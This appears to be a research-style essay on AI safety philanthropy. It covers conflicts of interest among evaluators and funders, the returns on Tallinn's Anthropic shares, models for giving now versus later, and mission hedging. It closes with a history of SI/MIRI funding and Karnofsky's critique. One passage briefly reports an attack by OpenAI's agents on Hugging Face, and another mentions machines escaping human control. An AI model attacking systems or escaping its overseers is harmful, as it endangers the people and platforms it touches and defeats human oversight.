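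Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on tracing money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that some of those people use the building it works in. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit someone they have dated or lived with. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time. Refusing the company's money is worthwhile, but it doesn't solve these problems.

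A funder's stake in one firm can also raise doubts about research on that firm's rivals. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a safety charity that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Nothing suggests that the money influenced Redwood's findings, but OpenAI could point out that Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from an early investor in Anthropic.

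### The accusation against Coefficient Giving

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause. She says she now knows that it did so "because they serve Anthropic's interests", and accuses it of lying to her.

Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have answered her in public. Transformer, which reported the accusation, printed a statement from Coefficient, but it was about working with more donors. Coefficient has separately urged other funders to correct its "blind spots" in AI safety. That request is sensible, but it doesn't explain why Coefficient turned down work on a pause.

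The refusal itself is weak evidence of a conflict of interest, because grant-makers often reject new groups and many people in 2023 honestly thought a pause was impossible or unwise. Suppose an unbiased grant-maker would turn down a new protest group 80% of the time, and one that wanted to protect Anthropic would do so 95% of the time. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should, after hearing of the refusal, put the chance that the grant-maker wanted to protect Anthropic at only about 54%.

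Elmore has said that SFF and the Future of Life Institute are among her group's funders. Tallinn, who pays for SFF, owned Anthropic shares, so a stake in the company doesn't always prevent grants to groups like hers. That may be because Tallinn left the decision to others, or because he favours strict limits on AI.

Coefficient's list of past grants can't settle the matter because it leaves out the charities that were refused. A fair test would also need the rejected applications and the reasons staff recorded at the time. Reviewers with no shares in AI companies or friends at them could then judge the same applications without knowing Coefficient's decisions. If they approved many more of the groups that want to restrict Anthropic but agreed with Coefficient about most other applicants, Elmore would have a much stronger case.

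## Investing now to give more later

An investor who can't influence an AGI company may still do good by donating the profits, if the money reaches safety researchers in time to make a difference.

### What early investors in Anthropic earned

Jaan Tallinn paid about $60 million for shares in Anthropic's first two funding rounds. At the November 2026 offer price, they were worth $15.6 billion, or 260 times what he paid, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, which uses Forbes estimates. If he had bought them all in May 2021, his money would have grown by about 175% a year.

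Forbes estimates that Jaan Tallinn owns 1.15% of Anthropic, but Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) reported that estimates of his stake differ by billions of euros. The stake was worth about $21 billion when trading opened on 19 November at $111.50 a share, according to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*. By 24 November, the shares were trading below the $83 offer price and the stake had lost more than $5 billion.

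Anthropic's valuation has grown much more than the value of Tallinn's stake. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) puts the company's valuation in the first round at $623 million, while PitchBook figures in NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* put it at $461 million. The listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about 2,400 times the higher figure. Tallinn's stake grew less partly because he bought some of his shares at a higher price in 2022, and because his shares became a smaller fraction of the total every time Anthropic sold new ones. He told Äripäev that several rounds had diluted his investment company's stake considerably.

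FTX did far worse with shares in the same company. It paid $500 million for an 8% stake, according to The Edge Singapore. After FTX went bankrupt, its estate had creditors to repay and couldn't wait for a better price, so it sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, roughly 2.6 times the purchase price. Even if later funding rounds had cut the stake in half, it would have been worth about $60 billion at the listing.

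Tallinn also had an early exit, from DeepMind. He owned about 1% of it when Google bought it in 2014 for $650 million, by Ámbito's figures, so his share of the price was about $6.5 million. He had invested in one of the world's leading AGI firms more than a decade before the boom, but Google's shareholders got most of the profit.

### Why one winner proves little

Tallinn's Anthropic shares are worth about 150 times the $100 million or so that he is reported to have put into more than a hundred start-ups. He would be far ahead even without his other successes, such as an indirect stake in the rocket company SpaceX that was worth about $250 million at the end of 2025. But another donor could have backed a hundred similar companies, missed Anthropic and lost money.

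To judge the strategy as it looked in 2021, a donor would need to know the odds. Suppose a start-up like Anthropic had a 2% chance of returning 260 times the investment and would otherwise return nothing. The average return would be 5.2 times the investment. If the chance was only 0.2%, investors would lose almost half their money on average. Tallinn's success is more likely under the first assumption, but one success among many donors and companies isn't enough to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

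People familiar with Tallinn's investment told CNBC that he didn't think it would be profitable, according to NDTV Profit. Ámbito reported that he had also asked Dario Amodei to look for offers from venture capitalists first. If venture capitalists would have paid about the same price, he had little reason to expect a better return than they usually get.

A donor could have had reason to be more optimistic than the venture capitalists. People who worried about AGI in 2021 often thought that AI would improve much faster than most investors expected, and they turned out to be right. But anyone who believed this also had to worry that AGI would arrive before they could sell the shares.

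Tallinn still can't sell his shares. Anthropic has restricted some holders of more than 0.5% of the company from selling for up to a year, and CzechCrunch reports that a restriction of this kind applies to him. If AGI arrives three years after the listing, a one-year lock-up will take up a third of the time he has to give the money away. Private sales are sometimes possible before a company goes public. The FTX estate found buyers in 2024, and Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, according to Transformer. But investors can't rely on such offers, and the price may be poor.

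Before the listing, Tallinn wrote that illiquidity was a big constraint on his giving, and that if AGI is very close, his policy of investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds "does not work too well". Äripäev estimated his fortune at €474 million in 2024 and €15.5 billion at the listing. He has given roughly $140 million to $150 million to work on AI safety, biological threats and other existential risks, and hasn't announced what he will do with his new wealth.

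### When waiting is worth it

A donor who invests now and gives later does more good, on average, if

*R* × *q* > *k*

Here *R* is the amount an invested dollar is expected to grow to, *q* is the chance that the donor gives the money in time for it to help, and *k* is the good a dollar of safety funding does now divided by the good it would do later. If a dollar now does twice as much good as a dollar in six years, and there is an 80% chance of giving the money in time, the investment has to grow to more than two and a half times its original value to do more good than giving now.

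The table applies this rule to a donor choosing in 2021 whether to wait until 2027, and to one choosing in 2027 whether to wait until 2030. The chances of giving in time are guesses, and I made them lower for the later donor because AGI is closer.

| Choice | $1 grows to | Chance of giving in time | Largest *k* at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2027, Tallinn's Anthropic shares | $260 | 80% | 208 |
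| 2021 to 2027, a good venture fund earning 20% a year | $2.99 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 2021 to 2027, a broad share index earning 7% a year | $1.50 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 2027 to 2030, AI shares that double | $2.00 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 2027 to 2030, a broad share index earning 7% a year | $1.23 | 75% | 0.9 |

With hindsight, buying Anthropic shares was clearly better than giving the money away in 2021, provided that Tallinn gives away a large part of their value in time. A dollar of safety funding is very unlikely to have done 208 times as much good in 2021 as it will in 2027.

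The venture fund is a fairer guide to what a donor could have expected in 2021, and by its figures the choice between giving and investing was close. The field was small, so a grant might have paid for the first year of a researcher who would be training others by 2027. Someone who thinks such grants did three times as much good as later ones should have given the money then. But researchers in 2021 had only weak models to study, and some of their work may not apply to later systems.

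Waiting looks much worse in 2027. In the last row of the table, a donor who holds an index fund for three years does less good than one who gives immediately, even if safety funding stays just as useful. Anthropic also can't repeat its early growth in time to help. Another 260-fold rise from $1.5 trillion would make it worth $390 trillion, more than three times the world's annual output. That might be possible after AGI has transformed the economy, but by then it would be too late to fund research on making the first AGI safe.

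The rule also overstates the value of AI shares, because it treats growth and the chance of giving in time as independent. AI shares may rise most when AGI is arriving soonest, leaving donors the least time to give. Suppose the shares are equally likely to quadruple or stay flat. If they quadruple, the donor has a 40% chance of giving in time, and if they stay flat, the donor is certain to. The rule multiplies the average growth of 2.5 by the average chance of 70%, and so predicts that the donor will give $1.75 in time for each dollar invested. The true average is $1.30.

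### How fast to spend

So far we have assumed that the donor gives on a single date, but a large funder can spend a little every year. In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model to find the best rate of spending for everyone funding work on AGI safety. In the model, unspent money earns a return, and past spending builds up research and influence that remain useful for some time. AGI could arrive in any year, and money still unspent by then can no longer help.

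If money earns 7% a year and there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives during the year, a dollar held back until next year is worth 1.07 × 0.9, or about 96 cents, even if safety funding stays just as useful. This favors giving sooner, but funders shouldn't spend everything at once. There are only so many good researchers to hire in one year, so the last million dollars would achieve much less than the first.

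Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year on AI risk, and up to 35% in some cases. They thought the actual rate was at most 3%. At the offer price, 5% of Tallinn's Anthropic shares alone would be $780 million a year, and 35% would be almost $5.5 billion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances, gave $41 million in 2024.

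That comparison is a little unfair to him, since he couldn't sell the shares, and in 2024 they were worth far less. The model's best spending rate also depends heavily on when AGI is likely to arrive, which nobody knows. But Cook and Corlouer were asking how fast all funders should spend as a group. If the others are spending too slowly, a single donor has a reason to spend faster than the group's ideal rate.

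### The money promised from Anthropic

Much more safety funding could soon come from other Anthropic shareholders. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL. Transformer put the same pledge at $37.8 billion in February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. The pledge's value has roughly tripled in nine months, and it could fall as quickly.

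Anthropic also plans to set aside 5% of its shares for an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. If this means 5% of the whole company, those shares would have been worth about $75 billion at the offer price. When employees give shares to charity, Anthropic adds some of its own Class N common stock. It had about 5,300 employees at the listing, and many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

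| Source | Size | Can the giver back out? | Reserved for AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion at the offer price | Apparently, until they hand over the shares | No |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion at the offer price | Depends on the fund's terms | Not by its name |
| Staff gifts and matching shares | Unknown | Not after a gift is complete | No, the employee chooses |
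| Giving What We Can pledge, signed by some staff | At least 10% of income | Yes | No |

The last row covers a public promise to give to effective charities. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have signed it, as has Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works there. According to Transformer, the promise isn't legally binding.

Some employees give through charitable accounts called donor-advised funds. A donor who puts shares into one gets the tax deduction immediately and can't take the money back, but can wait years before choosing which charities to support. The money may therefore arrive too late to help with AI safety. Daffy, a company that runs one of these services, expects Anthropic's employees to give quickly because they can see how fast AI is changing.

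The history of technology fortunes is less encouraging. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks the urgency of AI could make this generation different. David Callahan, who edits the website Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy. He still expects Anthropic's donors to keep their promises eventually. Their money may nevertheless come too late for research that has to finish before AGI arrives.

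Even if everyone gives promptly, much of the money will go to other causes. Many Anthropic employees have links to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where a dollar does the most good, and its members also support work on malaria, extreme poverty and animal suffering. The US Treasury Secretary has said that at least one co-founder will give to a savings programme for American children. If the founders gave away the $112 billion evenly over twenty years, AI safety would get $560 million a year if it received a tenth of the money, or $2.8 billion a year if it received half.

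### Giving before the flood

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of pandemics, argued that expected gifts of this kind make today's donations more valuable. If a charity will receive a lot of money next year, a donor who gives this year helps it while it is still short of cash. Kaufman said he would probably plan his own giving on that basis, according to Transformer.

Because of diminishing returns, a dollar can do more good now than later, when the field has more funding. Suppose that whenever a field's yearly funding doubles, an extra dollar does half as much good. If donors currently give the field $300 million a year and expect to give $1.5 billion in three years, a dollar does five times as much good now as it will then. To justify waiting, a donor would have to grow the money more than fivefold in three years, or almost sevenfold if there is only a 75% chance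 of giving it in time.

The argument for giving now is sound, but it depends on Anthropic's staff later giving to the groups the donor would have funded. Anthropic's share price could collapse before they give. When FTX failed, its charitable fund couldn't pay grants it had promised. Even if the money arrives, groups such as PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to get much of it, according to Transformer. For a donor who supports those groups, future gifts to other groups don't make today's dollar much more useful.

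Some grants become more useful if donors do have much more money to give later. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, spent months looking for what would stop it from growing quickly. It then raised investment to build a supply chain for phones, so that it can reach more people once it has more money. Safety donors could pay now to train researchers and find people who can run new organisations. Donors who receive billions in 2027 will then have more good projects to choose from, and a dollar spent on preparation could be worth more than one that keeps an existing project going until then.

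Kaufman's argument is particularly useful to small donors who already have cash. Anthropic's employees may fully agree with it but still have to wait for their lock-ups to end. Until then, these small donors are among the few who can act on it.

### Having more money when it is most useful

The amount of good a donation does can be very different if AGI is two years away than if it is thirty. We have ignored this so far by treating a share that doubles as equally good in every future. Mission hedging means holding assets that pay most in the futures where donations are most useful.

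Let *R* be what a dollar grows to and *U* the good that each dollar does when the donor gives it. The expected good is

E[*R* × *U*] = E[*R*] × E[*U*] + Cov(*R*, *U*)

E[*R*] and E[*U*] are averages over all possible futures. The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the investment tends to do well when money is more useful and negative if it tends to do well when money is less useful. The equation follows from the definition of covariance, so it holds whatever a donor believes about AI.

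Suppose AGI is equally likely to come soon or late, and a dollar spent on safety does 3 units of good if it comes soon and 1 if it comes late. An index fund doubles in both cases, so a dollar invested in it does 6 units of good or 2, an average of 4. AI shares triple if AGI comes soon and stay flat if it comes late. They also double on average, but a dollar invested in them does 9 units of good or 1, an average of 5. The extra unit is the covariance between the shares' growth and the good a dollar does. If a dollar instead did 1 unit of good when AGI came soon and 3 when it came late, AI shares would average only 3 units, while the index fund would still average 4.

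*When to diversify?* divides the covariance by the average usefulness of money and calls the result the "mission-correlated return", because it can be added to an ordinary return. It equals

*ρ* × *σ*<sub>U</sub> × *σ*<sub>R</sub>

where *σ*<sub>R</sub> is the volatility of the investment, *σ*<sub>U</sub> is the volatility of money's usefulness relative to its average, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.3 and volatilities of 15% and 25%, it is about 1.1% a year. That is enough to matter over ten years, but an investment that earns two percentage points more per year would easily beat it.

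### Investing in what you oppose

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran introduced mission hedging as a strategy for charitable foundations. In her model, a foundation makes grants to counteract an industry activity it opposes. When that activity grows, the firms earn more and the foundation needs more money. The foundation should therefore hold more shares in those firms than an ordinary investor would, a policy she calls "doubling down". This gives it more money when the problem is worse and less when its grants are less needed.

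Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea to other causes, including AI, and worked through a climate change example. A foundation has $1 million, and the world is equally likely to warm by 1°C or 4°C. A diversified portfolio earns $50,000 either way. Oil shares earn $10,000 if the world burns less fuel and warms by 1°C, and $60,000 if it burns more and warms by 4°C. He measured good in QALYs, each equal to one year of life in full health.

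| | 1°C of warming | 4°C of warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs per $1,000 spent | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Earnings from a diversified portfolio | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| QALYs from those earnings | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |
| Earnings from oil shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| QALYs from those earnings | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |

The foundation earns 30% less from oil shares but does 11% more good with the earnings. If it also gives away the original $1 million, which produces 55,000 QALYs on average under either plan, hedging raises the total by only about half a percent, from 57,750 to 58,050. The example assumes that grants are ten times as useful in the worse case. If they were only twice as useful, the oil shares would do less good than the alternative.

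Hillebrandt thought mission hedging might work best for AI risk, but only under certain conditions. The investor should buy shares in large public markets, where a purchase has little effect on the firm. Seed money for a start-up might create the harm the donor wants to prevent, so Tallinn's investment in Anthropic's first round was not the kind of hedge Hillebrandt had in mind. AI must also advance slowly enough for investors to sell their shares and spend the money.

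Readers also objected that harm and profit don't always rise together. If oil companies find a lot of new oil, people may burn more of it while the price falls and the companies earn less. Fierce competition among AGI firms could similarly speed up AI while destroying their profits. An accident or a strict new law might also lower AI share prices just when people most want to pay for safety research. Hillebrandt replied that a scandal would probably have little effect on prices unless it changed what AI companies could achieve, and pointed out that deaths caused by self-driving cars hadn't scared investors away.

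### Dickens's test for AI

In 2022, Michael Dickens, who writes about how donors should invest, tried to work out whether mission hedging is worthwhile for AI safety. He imagined donors with half their money in a single company's shares and half in a diversified portfolio. They could sell a few of those shares and put the proceeds into either the diversified portfolio or a group of AI shares chosen as a hedge.

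In his main model, he assumed that a dollar becomes more useful in proportion to AI progress. He compared safety research to drawing ideas from an urn in the hope of finding the one that makes AGI safe. If AGI is far away, someone else will probably draw that idea later, so an extra dollar spent looking for it makes less difference. If AGI is close, fewer draws remain, and each is more likely to matter.

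He then estimated the volatility of AI progress using three proxies. Yearly revenue growth across American industries from 1973 to 2013 had a volatility of about 18%. Improvement on AI benchmarks had a volatility of about 15%, and forecasts of when AGI would arrive implied a volatility of 4% to 9%. The industry figure draws on plenty of data but isn't about AI, while the AGI figure is based on very few forecasts.

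The correlations were the weakest part of the case for hedging. An industry's share returns had a correlation of only about 0.2 with its revenue growth. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with AI benchmark results, but the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had one of 0.15, so chipmakers were barely a better hedge than the index. Dickens thought that a carefully chosen portfolio could do better, but that its correlation would probably be 0.5 at most.

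Instead of hedging with AI shares, an investor could borrow to buy more of a broad portfolio. Dickens expected a world portfolio of shares and bonds to earn 5% a year with a volatility of 9%, and the AI hedge to earn 7% with a volatility of 25%. An investor who can tolerate a volatility of 30% and borrow at 2% could hold $3.33 of the world portfolio for each dollar of their own and earn about 12% a year. The same investor could hold only $1.20 of the hedge, for a return of 8%. In this simple comparison, the AI shares' value as a hedge would have to be worth another four percentage points a year to make up the difference.

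Dickens's full model also takes into account how much risk donors can bear and what they already own, and it is kinder to hedging.

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which the AI hedge beats the world portfolio |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 or more |
| 15% | 0.3 or more |
| 10% | 0.5 or more |
| Below 10% | None that is plausible |

He preferred a portfolio of shares chosen for traits associated with high returns in the past, such as a low price relative to the company's assets. He expected it to earn 9% a year, and hedging did worse than that portfolio even with his optimistic figures. Hedging also did worse in a second model, in which wealth compounds until AGI arrives, because fast AI progress leaves the money less time to grow. Overall, he thought there was a 70% chance that AI safety donors shouldn't move more money into a mission hedge.

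These results depend heavily on whether the donor can borrow cheaply. Dickens accepted that donors who can't borrow should probably hedge, because the diversified portfolio then loses its main advantage. Borrowing more than twice your own wealth is also risky, since a 30% fall in a portfolio worth 3.33 times the owner's own money would wipe out all of that money. Most small donors can't or shouldn't borrow this much, so the case against mission hedging is weaker for them than Dickens's main result suggests.

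The answer also depends heavily on how much more useful money would be if AGI came soon. In Jonas Vollmer's rough model, if AGI is close, AI shares earn 20% a year for ten years and a dollar is ten times as useful as it would be if AGI were far away. Holding AI shares is then worth an extra 2% a year overall. Another forum user pointed out that volatile shares compound more slowly than their average yearly return suggests. After correcting for this, the user found that the AI portfolio did 1.1% a year worse than the world market. If a dollar is instead a hundred times as useful when AGI is close, the AI portfolio does 24% a year better than the world market, even after the correction.

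### What the AI boom changes

Dickens finished his analysis before the boom in AI shares that began in 2023. He had complained that AI was only a small part of big companies such as Google, and that few companies worked only on AI. Now investors can buy shares in Anthropic, whose value depends almost entirely on its AI models. Its private valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion in September 2025, and passed $900 billion in May 2026. Dickens's correlation of 0.2 is probably too low for such a company.

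There is still very little data to replace it with. AI systems improved quickly and AI companies became much more valuable over the same few years, but this is only three or four yearly observations, all in the same direction. Over shorter periods, the link looks weak. In the three trading days after its debut, Anthropic's price fell by more than a quarter, from $111.50 to below $83, with no similar decline in AI capabilities. A hedge that moves this much for other reasons might lose half its value just before the donor needs the money.

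Higher volatility raises the mission-correlated return but lowers compound growth. With a correlation of 0.4 and a volatility of 20% for AI progress, shares with a volatility of 60% would have a mission-correlated return of 4.8% a year, well above anything in Dickens's estimates. But that volatility would also make compound growth roughly 18 percentage points a year lower than the average yearly return. A donor can accept that in a small part of a portfolio, but not in most of it.

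Someone who bought AI shares in 2022 did very well. This mainly supports an exception Dickens had already made for donors who expect AI companies to beat the market. He calculated that if the companies did so by just one percentage point a year, the hedge would look better than the world portfolio even on unfavourable assumptions. A donor who made that bet was right about prices, and would have profited whether or not safety money became more useful. A donor making the same bet in 2027 has to believe that investors still undervalue companies already valued in the trillions.

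The boom's largest effect may be on how much good each donated dollar does. Tallinn has argued that his giving is more needed if AI progresses faster, which is the assumption behind mission hedging. But the boom has also made many other safety donors rich. Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit, Anthropic's founders and thousands of its employees own the same shares as Tallinn. When those shares rise, safety charities can expect more money from all these donors at once, so each further dollar does less.

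Suppose safety funders have half their wealth in AI shares. If the shares triple because AI is advancing faster than expected, the funders' wealth doubles. If the need for safety work doubles too, an extra dollar is about as useful as before, and AI shares are no hedge. If the shares instead lose 80% of their value, the funders lose 40% of their wealth. AI would probably still be dangerous, so a donor who had kept money in something else could do an unusual amount of good with it.

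*When to diversify?*, written soon after the collapse of FTX, gives a similar warning. It treats all the assets that effective altruists intend to give away as a single portfolio, and assumes in one example that 30% of it is in one risky company. Buying more of that company's shares then has a large negative mission-correlated return, because the shares do well when charities already have plenty of money. The paper mainly advises most donors to hold assets that don't rise and fall with other donors' assets. It makes an exception for people who care only about AI risk, and suggests they might reasonably put about 20% of their money into AI shares. But that figure dates from before the listing, when safety charities could expect much less money from Anthropic's shareholders.

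A small donor who expects Anthropic's staff to give generously therefore has little reason to buy AI shares as a hedge. Tallinn, by contrast, already has nearly all his wealth in one company. Even if he is right that faster AI makes his money more useful, he could sell most of his shares when the lock-up ends and still have a larger hedge than almost any other donor. A crash would also reduce donations from Anthropic's other shareholders, so the sooner he sells, the less charities that rely on both would lose.

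## What donations to safety research have bought

Profits from AGI shares reduce risk only if donors can find safety work worth paying for. In 2012, donors had to use the records of SI and FHI, the two organisations Muehlhauser recommended, to judge whether such work existed.

### What a gift paid for

SI took in $1.63 million in 2012 and spent $1.31 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the charity's tax filings. About $1 million of the income came from donations, and a third of the spending went on pay. The $230,000 from that winter's matching challenge would have covered about two months of spending at that rate.

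In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and was helping to run it, asked staff at the Singularity Institute (SI) how it spent its money. SI was spending about $500,000 a year, according to his notes (Karnofsky, 2011). Eliezer Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and Anna Salamon $36,000. Visiting fellows got room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month. SI had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel.

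Much of this money paid for things other than safety research. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality, and SI's president, Michael Vassar, wanted to bring experts together to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet. Others were working on theory, including how a program could keep rewriting its own code without changing its goal. The *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) asked for $100,000 to redesign the website, write research papers and hold a bigger conference.

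In 2012, SI published 11 papers and held a one-week workshop on an open problem in making AI safe. MIRI told donors that the four participants, who included Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, thought they had made enough progress for one to three papers. Christiano was still developing the result a year later, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

FHI started mainly because of a large donation from the entrepreneur James Martin, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. By mid-2012, FHI had focused on AI for nine months and planned to continue for at least another year, so a donation then would have funded more AI research than its broad mission suggested. Bostrom, FHI's director, thought an academic institute was better placed to persuade academics and officials, while SI could more easily hire people with unusual backgrounds.

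### Karnofsky's case against SI

GiveWell (2010) published Karnofsky's view that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, though he was open to changing his mind. In May 2012, he explained his reasons for this view at length on LessWrong. His post became the most upvoted in the site's history, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*.

The Singularity Institute (SI) wanted to work out how to give an AGI goals that would make it friendly. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky argued that an AGI built this way would still be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if SI had a formal argument that its design was safe and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked it, because complicated plans usually fail if nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. He quoted Wei Dai, who had pointed out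 that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find an error in the proof or in their definition of security.

Muehlhauser replied that SI agreed the task was very hard, but thought disaster was almost certain if nobody tried. If so, Karnofsky's figure would still allow SI to lower the chance of disaster by up to ten percentage points. Karnofsky's first objection therefore seriously weakens the case for SI only if there is a safer way to build AGI.

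Karnofsky distinguished between an "agent", which chooses an action and carries it out, and a "tool", which works out the best action and explains it to a person. Google Maps is a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the user decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky believed that programmers could build AGI in the same way by leaving out the instruction to act. He thought people could then use the tool to help solve the safety problem, which would probably make SI's earlier theories useless. He also thought that SI was encouraging people to build agents, and that its work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would increase that risk.

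Yudkowsky replied that a planning tool powerful enough to be useful would contain much of the same machinery as an agent, so its builders would need the same expertise in safety. Its plans could also have dangerous consequences that its users failed to notice. Muehlhauser added that agents would be so useful that someone would build them. Even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this argument. He thought that a team reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would be unlikely to apply SI's theory, and that the world would instead need security measures against such teams.

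Both sides were partly right. Early chatbots were close to Karnofsky's tools, because they answered questions and left people to act on them. Companies then let AI models use computers and carry out long tasks on their own, as Muehlhauser had expected. But no leading firm is known to have used SI's mathematics to make its agents safe, which supports Karnofsky's doubts about who would apply the theory.

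His third objection was that SI's plans depended on a sudden jump to AGI. He expected specialised AI systems to change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory from 2012 would be irrelevant, and he compared some of SI's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought there was a better than 90% chance that the idea of "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would come to seem meaningless or unimportant.

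Muehlhauser answered that SI wanted to train experts who could change direction as AI developed, not just to perfect one theory. He also said that AI would be dangerous even without a sudden jump, because machines would eventually do most tasks and wouldn't necessarily do them as people wished. Karnofsky was largely right about the theory, since firms now train models in ways that owe little to SI's early work. But he was wrong about the underlying problem, since every leading AGI firm now researches how to give AI systems the right goals.

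### Was SI competent?

Karnofsky also doubted that SI could do the job even if it was worth doing. He found its arguments unclear and its supporters too sure of their own rationality. The best-known endorsers, Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, seemed to disagree with SI about what made AI dangerous. SI had also avoided setting goals that outsiders could check, such as building a commercially useful product. In 2009, someone stole $118,803 from SI, 22% of its $541,080 budget that year, which Karnofsky considered a major failure of hiring or financial control.

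Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, accepted many of these complaints about SI's past. He said that two former employees had taken the money, and that SI had won court judgments against both and recovered several thousand dollars. At least three employees and the treasurer now checked the accounts. He explained that SI had focused on building a movement first because a serious research team would need a few million dollars a year and mathematicians who cared about AI risk, and in earlier years SI could find neither.

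Some supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a gift. He rejected this reasoning, which would justify giving to anyone who promised a large enough benefit, however unlikely. SI's leaders also rejected it, because they thought the chance was much higher.

Karnofsky concluded that withholding money from SI would probably do more for its mission than donating, because it would give SI a stronger reason to improve. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put their money in a donor-advised fund and wait for better organisations. Muehlhauser thought that reforming SI would be easier than starting again, and that SI needed money to fix the faults Karnofsky had listed. Donors could reasonably side with either of them on this point, because SI was improving under new management but had given outsiders few ways to judge the quality of its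 research.

### What he changed his mind about

By 2016, Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, and had become an advocate of funding AI safety. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had once assumed experts must have good reasons for ignoring the Singularity Institute's concerns, but came to think that there was no established field of experts on the subject.

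Karnofsky's longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives several causes for the change. In 2013, he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Most of them either hadn't thought about the risks or worried that discussing them would look unserious. In 2014, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines much more intelligent than people could escape human control. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made SI's arguments more clearly and carefully than SI had. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem.

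He also lost confidence in the idea of tools. None of the AI researchers he had seen criticise the book had used that idea against it. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and thought it might make agents easier to build than tools. The inner workings of modern systems also seemed much harder to understand than he had assumed.

Karnofsky mainly changed his mind about the importance of the problem. He also credited SI with becoming better run, but his reversal doesn't show that it was an excellent charity in 2012. When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it said it had strong reservations about MIRI's research. A donor could have agreed with most of Karnofsky's later views and still preferred FHI.

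### Results and claims of influence

*Superintelligence* is probably the most valuable thing that donors to either organisation helped to pay for. Karnofsky described the book's effect on him while he controlled a large budget, so its influence is unusually well documented. But he also named other causes, including a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, and he might have changed his mind within a few years without the book. More money for AI safety also doesn't always make AI safer. Open Philanthropy went on to give OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and the benefits of that grant are hard to find.

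SI may have had a similar effect on Jaan Tallinn. SI's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn became a donor after he spent several days around San Francisco looking for someone who could refute SI's ideas and found no one. He has since given at least $140 million. If SI's persuasion was responsible for even a twentieth of that, it brought in at least $7 million, more than twice what SI spent from 2010 to 2012. But the story comes from SI, and Tallinn's interest in AI also led him to invest in AGI firms.

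MIRI's research is easier to document than its influence. It spent about $53 million from 2010 to 2024, according to tax filings collected by ProPublica.

| Period | MIRI's spending | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | $2.9 million | Conferences, online writing and some research |
| 2013–2017 | $7.2 million | Published mathematical research |
| 2018–2020 | $17.4 million | Research that it mostly kept private |
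| 2021–2022 | $12.1 million | Smaller research projects and a search for a new strategy |
| 2023–2024 | $13.4 million | Public communication and policy, with some research |

The best-known result of the second period is a 2016 paper on logical induction. It gives a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The method matters for the theory of how an ideal reasoner should think, but it is far too slow to run in a real AI system.

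MIRI kept much of its next research programme private because it feared that the results could help people build AGI. In December 2020, it told supporters that the programme had largely failed. Secrecy had reduced the risk of helping people build AGI, but it also meant that other researchers could learn little from $17.4 million of spending, some of which went to other work. Donors had to rely on MIRI's own account of how well the research was going. Publishing a description of the failed approaches might have been a useful compromise.

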